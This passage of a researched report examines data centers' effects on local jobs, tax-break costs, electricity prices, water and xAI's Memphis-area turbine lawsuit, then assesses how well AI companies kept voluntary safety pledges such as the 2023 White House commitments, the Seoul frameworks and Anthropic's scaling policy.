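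Two details suggest that the employment figure was too high. When Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state, it fell to 2.6 percent and was no longer statistically significant. When they replaced revenue with a yes-or-no measure of whether a county had ever had a data center, employment rose by about 19 percent, more than the 15 percent in Bahar and Wright's naive comparison. They included this calculation only as a diagnostic, but it suggests that the original instrument was picking up other kinds of growth. With the new instrument, they still report positive effects on total employment, payroll, income and wages.

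Their wage result covers all the wages that a county's residents report on their tax returns, not the pay of a typical worker. Total wages can rise mainly because more people live or work in a county. In the first version, total wages and the number of tax returns both rose by 5.9 percent, so wages per return hardly changed. That fits Bahar and Wright's finding that pay stays flat.

Home prices rose in both studies, by 2 to 5 percent in Bahar and Wright's. This benefits homeowners, but tenants whose pay has not changed are worse off if rents rise too.

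### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement is about jobs outside the industry.

| | Host counties compared with | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Places where companies canceled projects | Jobs in data processing and telecommunications | Up 56% and 43%, or 100–200 jobs |
| Hicks and colleagues | Other Texas counties | Growth in information, professional and construction jobs | Short-lived increases only |
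| Yue and Zeng | Similar counties without data centers | All jobs | Up about 3.5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties with less predicted data center growth | All jobs | Up 3.9% for each 2.7-fold increase in revenue |

The first and third rows do not strictly contradict each other, because a county could gain 150 data-processing jobs and thousands of others. But the thousands of other jobs would still need an explanation, and other evidence suggests a large spillover is unlikely.

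Some of that evidence comes from satellite images of light at night, which economists often use as a rough measure of economic activity. In Straight Arrow's *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Wright described a large increase in light at the data center site and little change around it: "It's a localized dot. It doesn't spread." The wider community around a big factory, by contrast, tends to brighten over time. Wright also said that many of the specialized jobs go to people from outside the community, especially in rural areas.

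A fifth study, from the MIT Center for Real Estate, also points to modest job gains. *This New Study Shows If Data Centers Are Actually Creating New Jobs* (Corbett, 2026) reports that the study covered 1,584 data centers operating between 2000 and 2023 and found about 2.74 local jobs per megawatt of capacity after three to five years, or about 137 jobs for a 50-megawatt data center. Most of the jobs were in transportation and warehousing or in professional and technical services. If data center workers were spending enough to transform the local economy, the effect should appear first in shops and restaurants, but the study found little change there.

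None of the employment data described here runs past 2024, so almost all of it predates the largest AI campuses. At the MIT ratio, Stargate's 1.2-gigawatt campus in Abilene would create about 3,300 local jobs, more than three times the permanent staff that Oracle forecasts. That total includes work off the site, but the calculation also assumes that a giant AI campus needs as many people per megawatt as earlier, smaller data centers did. It probably needs fewer, because newer chips draw much more power in the same space. In Texas, Hicks found larger employment effects from earlier data centers than from later ones, though the later ones had also had less time to show any.

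A campus like Abilene also doesn't fit neatly into either facility type. It has a landlord, like a colocation building, but it runs AI for a single large user, like a hyperscale one. If the difference between the types is real, nobody yet knows which estimate applies to a campus like this.

The best-supported estimate is that an ordinary large data center adds 100 to 200 lasting jobs in closely related industries. A cluster of data centers in a metropolitan area may well add more, but the studies that show gains of several percent have not fully separated the effect of the data centers from the growth that attracted them.

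### Did the tax break bring the data center?

These studies estimate what happens when a data center arrives. To judge a tax break, an evaluator also needs the but-for share.

The most useful general estimate is still Bartik's range of 2 to 25 percent, which covers business incentives of all kinds. The Upjohn Institute's *How effective are local economic development incentives?* explains that Bartik reviewed 34 estimates from 30 studies, and sorted the studies into three groups by likely bias rather than simply averaging the estimates. One of the groups probably overstates what incentives achieve.

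Bartik notes in *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives* that many studies have that problem. For example, it can arise when companies already planning to expand are the most likely to apply for an incentive. If they then grow faster than companies that did not apply, a researcher may credit the incentive with growth they had already planned. Bartik's range is so wide partly because it allows for such errors.

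Data centers could fall outside Bartik's range. They don't need to be close to customers, particularly for AI training, so in principle a developer can choose among many states, and the tax breaks can be unusually generous. But only some places can supply hundreds of megawatts of power. Georgia's estimate of 30 percent, the best available for data centers specifically, is just above Bartik's upper limit.

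Brookings reports that state incentives equal about 2 percent of construction investment in hyperscale counties and about 62 percent in colocation counties. A company is unlikely to choose a worse site for a billion-dollar campus to save 2 percent. In their magazine extract, Bahar and Wright therefore concluded that hyperscale projects are "largely investments that would have happened anyway", while the biggest subsidies go to the facilities with the smallest local benefits.

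The percentages are rougher than they look. In their May paper, Bahar and Wright took the ten states that publish the cost of their incentives and divided each state's annual total among its host counties. They added up ten years of these amounts, discounted at 3 percent a year, and compared the sum with a construction cost of $1,500 per square foot. But their sample leaves out established markets such as Northern Virginia, which surely receives most of Virginia's subsidy. If they assigned the whole state total to the remaining counties, they overstated the subsidy there. If they also ignored project size when dividing the total, the share would look too high in counties with small buildings, which may partly explain the 62 percent. Both figures also leave servers out of the investment, although tax relief on servers is a large part of what companies save.

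The 2 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it seems that projects would have happened anyway, because a developer's choice depends on the difference between its two best sites. If one would cost $1 billion and the other $1.01 billion, a $20 million tax break on the second will decide the matter, even though it is only 2 percent of the total. If the second site lacks power, no plausible tax break will win the project. The small share makes it less likely that incentives sway hyperscale projects, but it can't show how often they do.

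A better test would compare similar states that changed their tax breaks by different amounts, which is the kind of data Bartik said researchers needed. Most states offer the same exemption, so researchers have had few differences to study. Maine's repeal and Washington's narrower terms may provide some variation within a few years.

### The cost of one additional job

Suppose a hyperscale campus costs $1 billion to build, the state gives it incentives worth 2 percent of that, or $20 million, and the area gains 150 lasting jobs. Bahar and Wright describe a construction cost of $500 million to $2 billion as typical, and 150 is the midpoint of their current range for lasting jobs.

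If the tax break brought the campus, the state gave up $133,000 per job. If only a quarter of such campuses came because of the tax break, it created an average of 37.5 jobs per campus (150 × 0.25), at $533,000 each. As with the treasurer's fiscal return, the cost should arguably exclude tax on the campuses that came because of the break, since the state would never have collected it otherwise. The state then loses an average of $15 million per campus, or $400,000 per additional job.

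| But-for share | Additional jobs per campus | Cost per additional job | Cost counting only tax the state would have collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (what companies tend to claim) | 150 | $133,000 | $0 |
| 30% (Georgia's estimate) | 45 | $444,000 | $311,000 |
| 25% (top of Bartik's range) | 37.5 | $533,000 | $400,000 |
| 2% (bottom of Bartik's range) | 3 | $6.7 million | $6.5 million |

Bahar and Wright cite a typical cost of $25,000 to $50,000 per job for state incentives. The figure in the last column would fall to $50,000 only if the but-for share were about 73 percent, nearly three times the top of Bartik's range.

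The $400,000 figure depends less on the number of jobs than on the but-for share. It falls to $300,000 with 200 jobs instead of 150, and rises to $600,000 with 100. Moving the but-for share from the top of Bartik's range to the bottom multiplies the figure by 16.

The example understates the cost per job in some ways. It leaves out local abatements, which in El Paso and Abilene are worth far more than $20 million, and it attributes to a single campus jobs that may have taken several data centers to create. But it also leaves out temporary construction work and the property tax that an additional campus would pay, which makes the cost look higher. The jobs may also last a long time. Over ten years, $400,000 per job comes to $40,000 a year, which a struggling county might accept if its own residents got the jobs.

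Hicks and colleagues call the Texas incentives, which will cost a projected $9 billion by 2030, an inefficient way to create local jobs. The case for subsidizing colocation looks even weaker if the 62 percent figure is roughly right. A $100 million building would then receive $62 million, three times as much as the billion-dollar campus in the example. A subsidy that large is more likely to change a developer's mind, but it would attract a landlord whose tenants may employ hardly anyone nearby.

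## Measured effects on electricity bills, water and air

Most people who live near a data center will never work there, but they share its power grid, water supply and air. Companies that need permits and grid connections therefore promise to protect their neighbors from higher bills, water shortages and pollution. In 2026 several of the largest AI companies pledged to pay for their own power. Economists still disagree about whether data centers had been raising other customers' bills before then.

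### The 2026 pledges on power

Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) set out the first of these pledges on January 13. It promised communities where Microsoft builds, owns and operates data centers that the company would "ensure our datacenters don't increase your electricity prices". The specific steps are narrower. Microsoft will ask utilities and state commissions to charge it enough to cover the cost of serving its data centers. It will also pay for the transmission lines and substations those centers need, and contract for power in advance.

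Microsoft can't set its own rates, so residents' prices could rise even if it did everything on this list. The wording also seems to leave out data centers that Microsoft leases from others. President Trump had announced that the company would make "major changes" so that Americans would not pay for its power, according to E&E News' *Microsoft vows to shield utility customers from data center costs*.

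In February Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, promised to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers. It also promised to bring new power plants online to match its demand. Until they are running, it said it would estimate and cover any increase in market prices that its demand causes. These commitments apply to data centers that Anthropic develops with partners. For capacity it leases in existing data centers, it said only that it was "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices.

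On March 4, seven companies signed a joint pledge to the federal government guaranteeing that their data centers will not increase household electricity costs. They also pledged to "build, bring, or buy" the power they need, pay for new delivery infrastructure, and negotiate separate rates that they will pay whether or not they use the electricity (White House, *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation*, 2026). The Washington Times (2026) listed the signers as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.

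| Pledge | Made to | Main promise | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, January | Communities near its own data centers | Ask for rates that cover its full costs | State commissions approve rates, but nobody is responsible for checking the wider promise |
| Anthropic, February | US electricity customers | Pay for grid upgrades and cover price increases | Nobody named, though outside experts would help estimate price increases |
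| Seven companies, March | The president and US households | Supply or buy new power and pay for its delivery | Nobody named, and no penalty |

All three commitments are voluntary and become enforceable only where a regulator turns them into a binding rate or a utility puts them in a contract. Microsoft says it supports a rate in Wisconsin that would charge "Very Large Customers" the cost of the electricity needed to serve them. If Wisconsin's regulators adopt that rate, they can enforce it even if Microsoft drops its pledge.

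It is too early to judge any of these pledges by their effect on bills, because new power plants and transmission lines take years to build and none of the price studies described below includes data from after the pledges. For now, outsiders can check whether the companies have asked for the rates and signed the contracts they promised.

### How a data center can raise or lower other people's bills

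Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its power plants and lines cost $600 million a year regardless of how much it sells. That comes to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, and fuel adds 4 cents. A new data center then uses another billion kilowatt-hours a year, a steady load of about 114 megawatts.

| What happens | Price for other customers | Yearly bill for a household using 10,000 kWh |
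|---|---|---|
| Before the data center | 10.0¢ | $1,000 |
| The grid has spare capacity | 9.5¢ | $945 |
| New equipment costs $60 million a year, shared by all | 10.0¢ | $1,000 |
| New equipment costs $150 million a year, shared by all | 10.8¢ | $1,082 |
| The data center pays the whole $150 million | 10.0¢ | $1,000 |
| It pays the $150 million, but tighter supply adds 0.5¢ to everyone's energy cost | 10.5¢ | $1,050 |

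In the second row, the utility spreads the same $600 million over 11 billion kilowatt-hours instead of 10 billion. Other customers break even when the new equipment costs 6 cents for each kilowatt-hour the data center uses, which is what the existing equipment costs per kilowatt-hour. If the new equipment costs more than that and all customers share the cost, their bills rise.

The effect in the last row is the hardest for a pledge to address. The data center has paid for every wire and power plant built to serve it, yet other customers pay an extra $50 million a year because it competes with them for power. Anthropic's pledge covers this effect directly. The federal pledge addresses it indirectly, because new power plants would relieve the shortage only if they open at about the same time as the data centers.

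Both kinds of increase have occurred in the region run by PJM, a grid operator that serves 65 million people in 13 states. Customers in seven of those states are paying for $4.4 billion of transmission upgrades made for data centers between 2022 and 2024, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center for Energy Policy. Brookings reports that PJM's power supply costs rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and that data centers accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase. Those totals match the results of PJM's capacity auctions, which pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Data centers' share of the increase is about $8 billion, or roughly $125 per resident, although businesses pay part of it.

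### Three studies of electricity prices

Yue and Zeng estimated that retail electricity prices rise by about 5 percent after a data center starts operating. They could study only counties where a utility's service area was local enough to isolate the effect. Most utilities cover several counties, so the 5 percent may not apply to their customers. Yue and Zeng also found this effect harder to estimate than the others they studied, and warned that it is "not universal". Prices in fast-growing counties might have risen without a data center, an objection that also applies to their job estimates.

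The first version of the study by Alvarez and colleagues also found higher prices in 2005, 2010, 2015 and 2020, though the size of the effect is hard to interpret. By 2020, each 2.7-fold increase in a county's data center revenue had raised the price measure by 0.009, which the paper reports as about 0.9 percent. On that reading, the measure's rise of 0.038 in the average county between 1995 and 2020 would be only about 3.8 percent, but US electricity prices rose by about half. The measure makes more sense in dollars per kilowatt-hour, because prices rose by nearly 4 cents. If so, the estimated effect is 0.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, or closer to 9 percent of the 2020 price.

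The effect almost disappeared when Alvarez and colleagues compared counties only with others in the same state. Prices in states with many data centers may have been rising for other reasons. Or the comparison may have missed a real increase, because neighboring counties often share a utility and therefore a price. In the revised version, which uses a new instrument, they still find that data centers raise electricity prices, but the increases "emerge later".

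Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared 48 states from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that residential prices fell by about 0.4 percent for every 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity. They attribute the fall to economies of scale, as in the second row of the example. They also argue that new power plants tend to cost less per kilowatt-hour than the existing mix, so lasting growth in demand can lower the average price. Watten and Blanford work at the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its funding from utilities.

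Their instrument was the length of highway that the 1947 interstate plan gave each state. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates and data centers need fiber, so states with more highway should attract more data centers. Watten and colleagues adjusted for population and economic output, and assumed that the plan is connected to today's electricity prices only through data centers. That assumption is debatable because highway length also reflects a state's land area, which can affect the cost of power lines and the supply of cheap sites for wind farms. They got a similar result after accounting for new wind, solar, gas and storage capacity, which answers part of the objection.

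The estimate is also imprecise, and the true fall could be less than half as large or more than three times as large. When Watten and colleagues compared states without using the instrument, the effect was close to zero, and so was the effect on year-to-year price changes. They calculate that data centers lowered the average residential customer's rates by 6 percent between 2019 and 2024, but they base that figure on their estimate for the whole decade. Their separate estimate for 2019 to 2024 would give a fall of about 3 percent.

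| | What it compares | Data | Estimated effect on prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and Zeng | Counties with local utilities, before and after a data center opens | County prices | Up about 5% |
| Alvarez and colleagues, first version | Counties with more or less predicted data center growth | County prices, 1995–2020 | Up, but near zero within states |
| Watten and colleagues | States with longer or shorter planned highways | State residential prices, 2015–2024 | Down about 0.4% per 10% more capacity |

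The results may be partly compatible, because a small utility could have to raise its prices to serve one large data center even while average prices across the state fall. State comparisons also miss costs that cross state lines. If a data center in Virginia raises capacity prices in Ohio as well, comparing the two states hides the increase. Watten and colleagues tested for effects from neighboring states and found a small increase that was not statistically significant, but their instrument worked very poorly in that test.

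The data Watten and colleagues used also end in 2024, before PJM's customers began paying the higher capacity costs in June 2025. The researchers warn that their result could reverse if there are shortages of gas turbines and transformers, or if utilities build for data centers that never arrive. Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have responded to the second risk by seeking minimum bills or long-term contracts from large new customers.

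*Processing Power*, a Federal Reserve working paper, uses a model of wholesale electricity markets to estimate that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by an average of 3 to 5 percent nationwide, and by much more near the main clusters. Prices could rise by 50 percent by 2028 if developers build all the data centers they have proposed and use them heavily. If wholesale power makes up half of a retail bill, a 3 to 5 percent increase adds about 1.5 to 2.5 percent to the bill. The model calculates which power plants would run each hour, so it includes the cost of turning on more expensive plants but not the savings from sharing the cost of power lines among more customers.

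Data centers probably had little effect on the average American's electricity bill before 2025, and it is unclear whether they raised or lowered it. PJM's costs are stronger evidence that data centers raise bills where power is scarce. That makes the companies' pledges more valuable in PJM than in places with spare capacity, where a new data center might have lowered bills anyway. Even there, the effect depends on how each state and utility divides costs among customers, as Georgia Tech notes in its account of Yue and Zeng's work.

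### Water promises are harder to check

In January Microsoft also promised to use 40 percent less water per unit of computing across the data centers it owns by 2030. The company could meet that target and still use 20 percent more water in total if its computing doubled.

Microsoft also says it will return more water than it withdraws, in the same water districts, through projects such as repairing leaky pipes and restoring wetlands. A repaired pipe gives a town more water right away, but a restored wetland may not refill a well during the same summer that the data center draws it down. Microsoft says it uses recognized methods to calculate how many gallons such projects return, but residents would need to see the calculations to judge whether those gallons are comparable to the ones withdrawn.

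The most useful promise may be Microsoft's pledge to publish its water use for each region where it has data centers. A town needs those figures to compare the water Microsoft withdraws with the water it replenishes. The pledge does not name an independent auditor.

There is some evidence that data centers increase demand on public water systems. In their revised study, Alvarez and colleagues found that withdrawals for public supply rose and stayed higher after data centers expanded. Cooling may not account for all of the increase, since they also found that host counties gained jobs and businesses. Newer designs may use less water. Microsoft says its closed-loop systems in Wisconsin and Georgia need no drinking water for cooling, and in Quincy, Washington, it worked with the city to build a plant that treats and reuses cooling water.

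### Pollution from power plants

Most of the air pollution from data centers comes from the power plants that supply them, which may be far away. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, estimated the damage by combining each data center's power needs with the pollution that extra demand causes in its region. They put local air pollution damage at $1.2 million a year for a typical data center that opened between 2010 and 2023, and $4.9 million a year for one opening or planned between 2024 and 2030.

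The newer data centers are about five times as large, so damage per megawatt has not risen. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues attribute about 97 percent of the projected growth in pollution to the industry's growth and 3 percent to where companies are building. They also found that data centers are not systematically located in poorer or less white neighborhoods. These are modeled national estimates based on the regional grid, so they do not measure the pollution people breathe next to a data center with its own gas turbines.

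### xAI's gas turbines near Memphis

A company that generates its own electricity can keep its power costs off other people's bills, but its neighbors then live beside a power plant. xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed the federal pledge in March 2026. By then it had installed a large gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi, to power Colossus 2, a data center just across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee.

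xAI had faced a similar dispute at its first Memphis data center, Colossus 1, near the historically Black community of Boxtown. Local leaders argued that the turbines there qualified for an exemption for "nonroad engines", which covers some portable machines. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, pointed out that the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had since rejected this reading. In a revised rule, the EPA wrote that it had historically regulated even portable turbines "as stationary sources".

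The NAACP (2026) alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed and started 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without an air permit. Nobody seems to dispute that the turbines lacked a permit, but xAI says they did not need one because they sit on trailers and so count as temporary mobile units. Mississippi's environmental regulator agreed, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. *Trump admin tries to block Clean Air Act lawsuit* reported that the regulator authorized xAI in writing to use the turbines until permanent ones were ready. However, xAI had not gone through the permit process for a major source of pollution.

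The NAACP replies that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. It sued in April 2026 under a provision of the Clean Air Act that lets private groups enforce the law. It asked the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, require the best available pollution controls and impose fines. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) reports a maximum fine of $124,400 per day of violation.

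The maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year is about $45 million, a small sum for a company building at this scale. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion. An order to shut the turbines down could matter more, because xAI would need another source of power.

Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, says on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, that the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. It says the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year, and that the unpermitted turbines could emit up to 180 tons of fine particles and 19 tons of formaldehyde, a carcinogen. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing* reported that the number of turbines had reached 57 by mid-May. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX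 loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports a later allegation of more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde.

These figures are potential emissions, not measurements. Actual emissions depend on how many turbines run, how long they run and what pollution controls they use. An operator normally has to analyze the effect on local air before getting a permit for a major source of pollution. xAI skipped that process, which also left residents without an official estimate of the harm.

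On June 15, xAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the NAACP had no standing to sue. The same day, the Justice Department filed *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal*, asking to join the case as a plaintiff and then dismiss it. The department argued that private groups cannot demand enforcement that the government has chosen to forgo, and that cutting off the power would threaten national security. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI* that EPA Administrator Lee Zeldin backed the motion in July. His support is in tension with the agency's own rule, although the government's argument was about who may enforce the law, not whether turbines need permits.

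xAI made a similar argument in its July reply. According to MLex's *XAI files reply in support of dismissing US case* (2026), the company accused the NAACP of interfering with decisions that Congress had left to government regulators. There is something to this, since a company that follows its state regulator's written instructions has a reasonable claim to rely on them. But Congress also wrote the provision for private suits, which is of little use if it applies only when regulators already agree.

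The court rejected the government's request on October 20. Days later, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government could end the suit. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes her conclusion that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources'" under Mississippi's federally approved air rules. Brown did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, but she rejected the company's main argument for not needing a permit.

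## Scorecards of voluntary safety pledges

Nobody is responsible for checking the 2026 pledges on power bills, and the same was true of the first safety pledges that AI developers made to governments. Researchers have tried to check the safety pledges by scoring companies on what they publish. These scorecards are a little like the state audits of data centers, but the terms being checked are vaguer, the companies supply most of the evidence, and a low score brings no penalty beyond some embarrassment.

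### Eight promises to the White House

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with them. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the companies' pledges. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share what they learn about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to guard unreleased model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a model, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to label AI-generated sound and images, report what each model can and cannot do, study harms to society such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems such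 as cancer and climate change.

The promises about particular models cover only those more powerful than "the current industry frontier", and it is unclear whether "current" means July 2023 or the day a model is released. If it means the release day, these promises do not cover a model slightly weaker than the best rival model. The companies also intended to keep their commitments only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

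### Did the pledges buy lighter regulation?

Officials described the companies' pledges as a step toward new laws. The White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". When the second group of companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the pledges "an important bridge to government action".

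The companies did not publicly ask for anything in return. Microsoft even said it would support licensing for highly capable models (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*). Inflection's chief executive called the commitments a "small but positive first step" (VentureBeat, *White House got AI firms to agree to voluntary safeguards*).

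A year later, companies and their lobbyists cited the pledges in a campaign against a binding law. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols and be able to shut their models down, and made them liable for some serious harms. OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate such models, and listed the White House commitments among the federal efforts already under way.

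The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) made the connection more directly, telling legislators that the country needed a national approach instead of fragmented state rules, "which is why many of our members have signed on" to the commitments. In September it again cited its members' support for the commitments when it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, which he did that month.

This is good evidence that the industry used the pledges to argue against regulation. It is much weaker evidence that the argument worked, because Newsom had heard many other objections, including some from members of Congress. It is also weak evidence of why the companies signed, because the Chamber gave its explanation 13 months after the first signatures, while it was lobbying to defeat a bill.

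OpenAI's letter also said the commitments "reinforced our existing practices", which suggests that OpenAI would have done much of the same work without them and that the government may not have gained much. OpenAI had also pointed to President Biden's executive order on AI as part of the federal alternative, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

### What 16 companies could document

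*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories. It split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For red-teaming, it checked whether a company tests its own models, whether outsiders test them, and whether the tests cover every risk the commitment names.

Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, or 76 percent, and settled the rest in discussion with the whole team. They accepted only information that the companies themselves had released by December 31, 2024.

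| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 each | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 each | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 11 each | 37% |
| Apple | 4 | 13% |

The average score was 53.3 percent, according to the results section of Wang and colleagues' paper in the proceedings of AIES, a conference on AI and ethics. The paper's abstract gives 54 percent, and the abstract on the proceedings website gives 52 percent. The scores in the table average 52.5 percent, so the differences probably come from small corrections to a few companies' scores.

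The top six companies all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes safety guidance. They averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. The first seven signatories also did better (69 percent) than the eight that joined in September 2023 (45 percent). Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments better matched the first seven's existing business practices. If so, some high-scoring companies had promised to do what they were already doing.

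Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 got zero, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia. (The results section gives 22.9 percent, but that can't be right. No company scored above two-thirds, so with 11 zeros the average could not exceed 21 percent.)

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to earn a point, not that the company left its weights unprotected. Only the sixth commitment, on reporting models' abilities and limits, requires companies to publish anything, and a company has good reasons not to describe its defenses to potential thieves. Some of the 11 companies also develop few models, so they have little to guard.

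The same problem affects the indicator for sharing information with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met it, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, access to their models. Another company could have briefed officials privately, as it had promised, and still scored zero.

Companies have less excuse for saying nothing about some of the other commitments. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and the average score was 34 percent. A reward can't encourage reports if nobody has heard of it, so a company that doesn't mention one has probably not kept its promise. Even for the security of model weights, at least one company met each indicator, so companies can disclose something without helping thieves.

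High scores can also be misleading. The average for labeling AI-generated sound and images was 92 percent, but half of the companies got full marks automatically because they made no models that produce either. Without those 32 automatic points, the companies met 49 percent of the remaining indicators. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

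The indicators also record whether a company did something, but rarely how well it did it. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a one-year review of the commitments, cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through internal tests of its GPT-4o model in a single week. A whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

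Transformer also quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, as saying that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, though often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid for reports of some flaws but not for jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its safety rules. OpenAI's program excluded all problems with its models. Wang and colleagues, who had five more months of evidence, gave OpenAI both points for its reward program. Either OpenAI had widened the program by then, or the scorers interpreted the promise more generously than Stein-Perlman did.

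Some of the promises led to, or at least coincided with, real work. In Amazon's reply to questions from the Brennan Center for Justice, Schrantz (2025) wrote that the company had worked with specialist firms on testing for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and that it puts invisible watermarks in the images and videos its models generate. Google told the center that it had helped set up a $10 million fund for outside safety research and had extended its watermarking tool to text and video.

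These efforts are substantial, and outsiders can check several of them, but it is much harder to tell whether the companies would have made them without the pledges. Google described its work as building on efforts that began in 2014, and companies have commercial reasons to test their products and publish what the products can do. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which also serves as advertising. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report within six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to show whether the promise changed anything.

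### The Seoul pledge to publish safety frameworks

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The 16 included all seven of the first White House group, as well as xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and China's Zhipu.

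A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which AI risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, and to explain how they would keep their models below those thresholds. They also agreed that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below the thresholds.

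The promise to publish a safety framework by the French summit is easier to check than most of the White House commitments because it has a deadline. Anthropic already had a framework, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had followed within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs shortly before the summit. xAI had only a draft by then and finished it in August 2025.

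In early 2026, Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, counted 12 companies with frameworks, including Anthropic, so at least four of the 16 Seoul signatories still had none a year after the deadline. Each company sets its own thresholds, and governments contribute only "as appropriate", so a company could meet the deadline with a framework that would never stop it from releasing anything.

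Google's case shows how much room the wording of the Seoul commitments leaves for argument. In March 2025 the company released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" version, and published its safety documentation only weeks later. Critics, including a group of British parliamentarians, accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google said it had tested the model, was meeting its commitments and would publish full documentation once the model was no longer experimental.

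The Seoul text does not settle this, because it requires public reporting without saying when. The White House commitments are firmer, since companies promised a report for "all new significant model public releases". To claim it had kept that promise, Google would have to argue that an experimental release was not a significant public one, which is a weak argument if the public can already use the model. Publishing documentation late is a smaller failing than running no tests, but until outsiders read the documentation, they cannot rule out that the company ran none.

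### Anthropic's promise to pause

The Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model resembled one Anthropic had made eight months earlier. In September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to introduce stricter safeguards, and to pause if it could not do so in time. The company called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections.

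Anthropic's pledge always had an exception, which at first covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival on course to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, from October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, and would then press the US government to act.

Anthropic's policy did change its behavior. In May 2025 the company activated stricter safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. It says it did this as a precaution when it could not tell whether a model had passed the threshold.

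That same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). It argued that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference to the risk. That may be true, but the timing shows how easily a company can relax a standard it wrote for itself. Washington State's legislators similarly eased the job requirement for rural data centers a month after setting it.

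Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the general commitment to pause.

| | Before version 3.0 | Since version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
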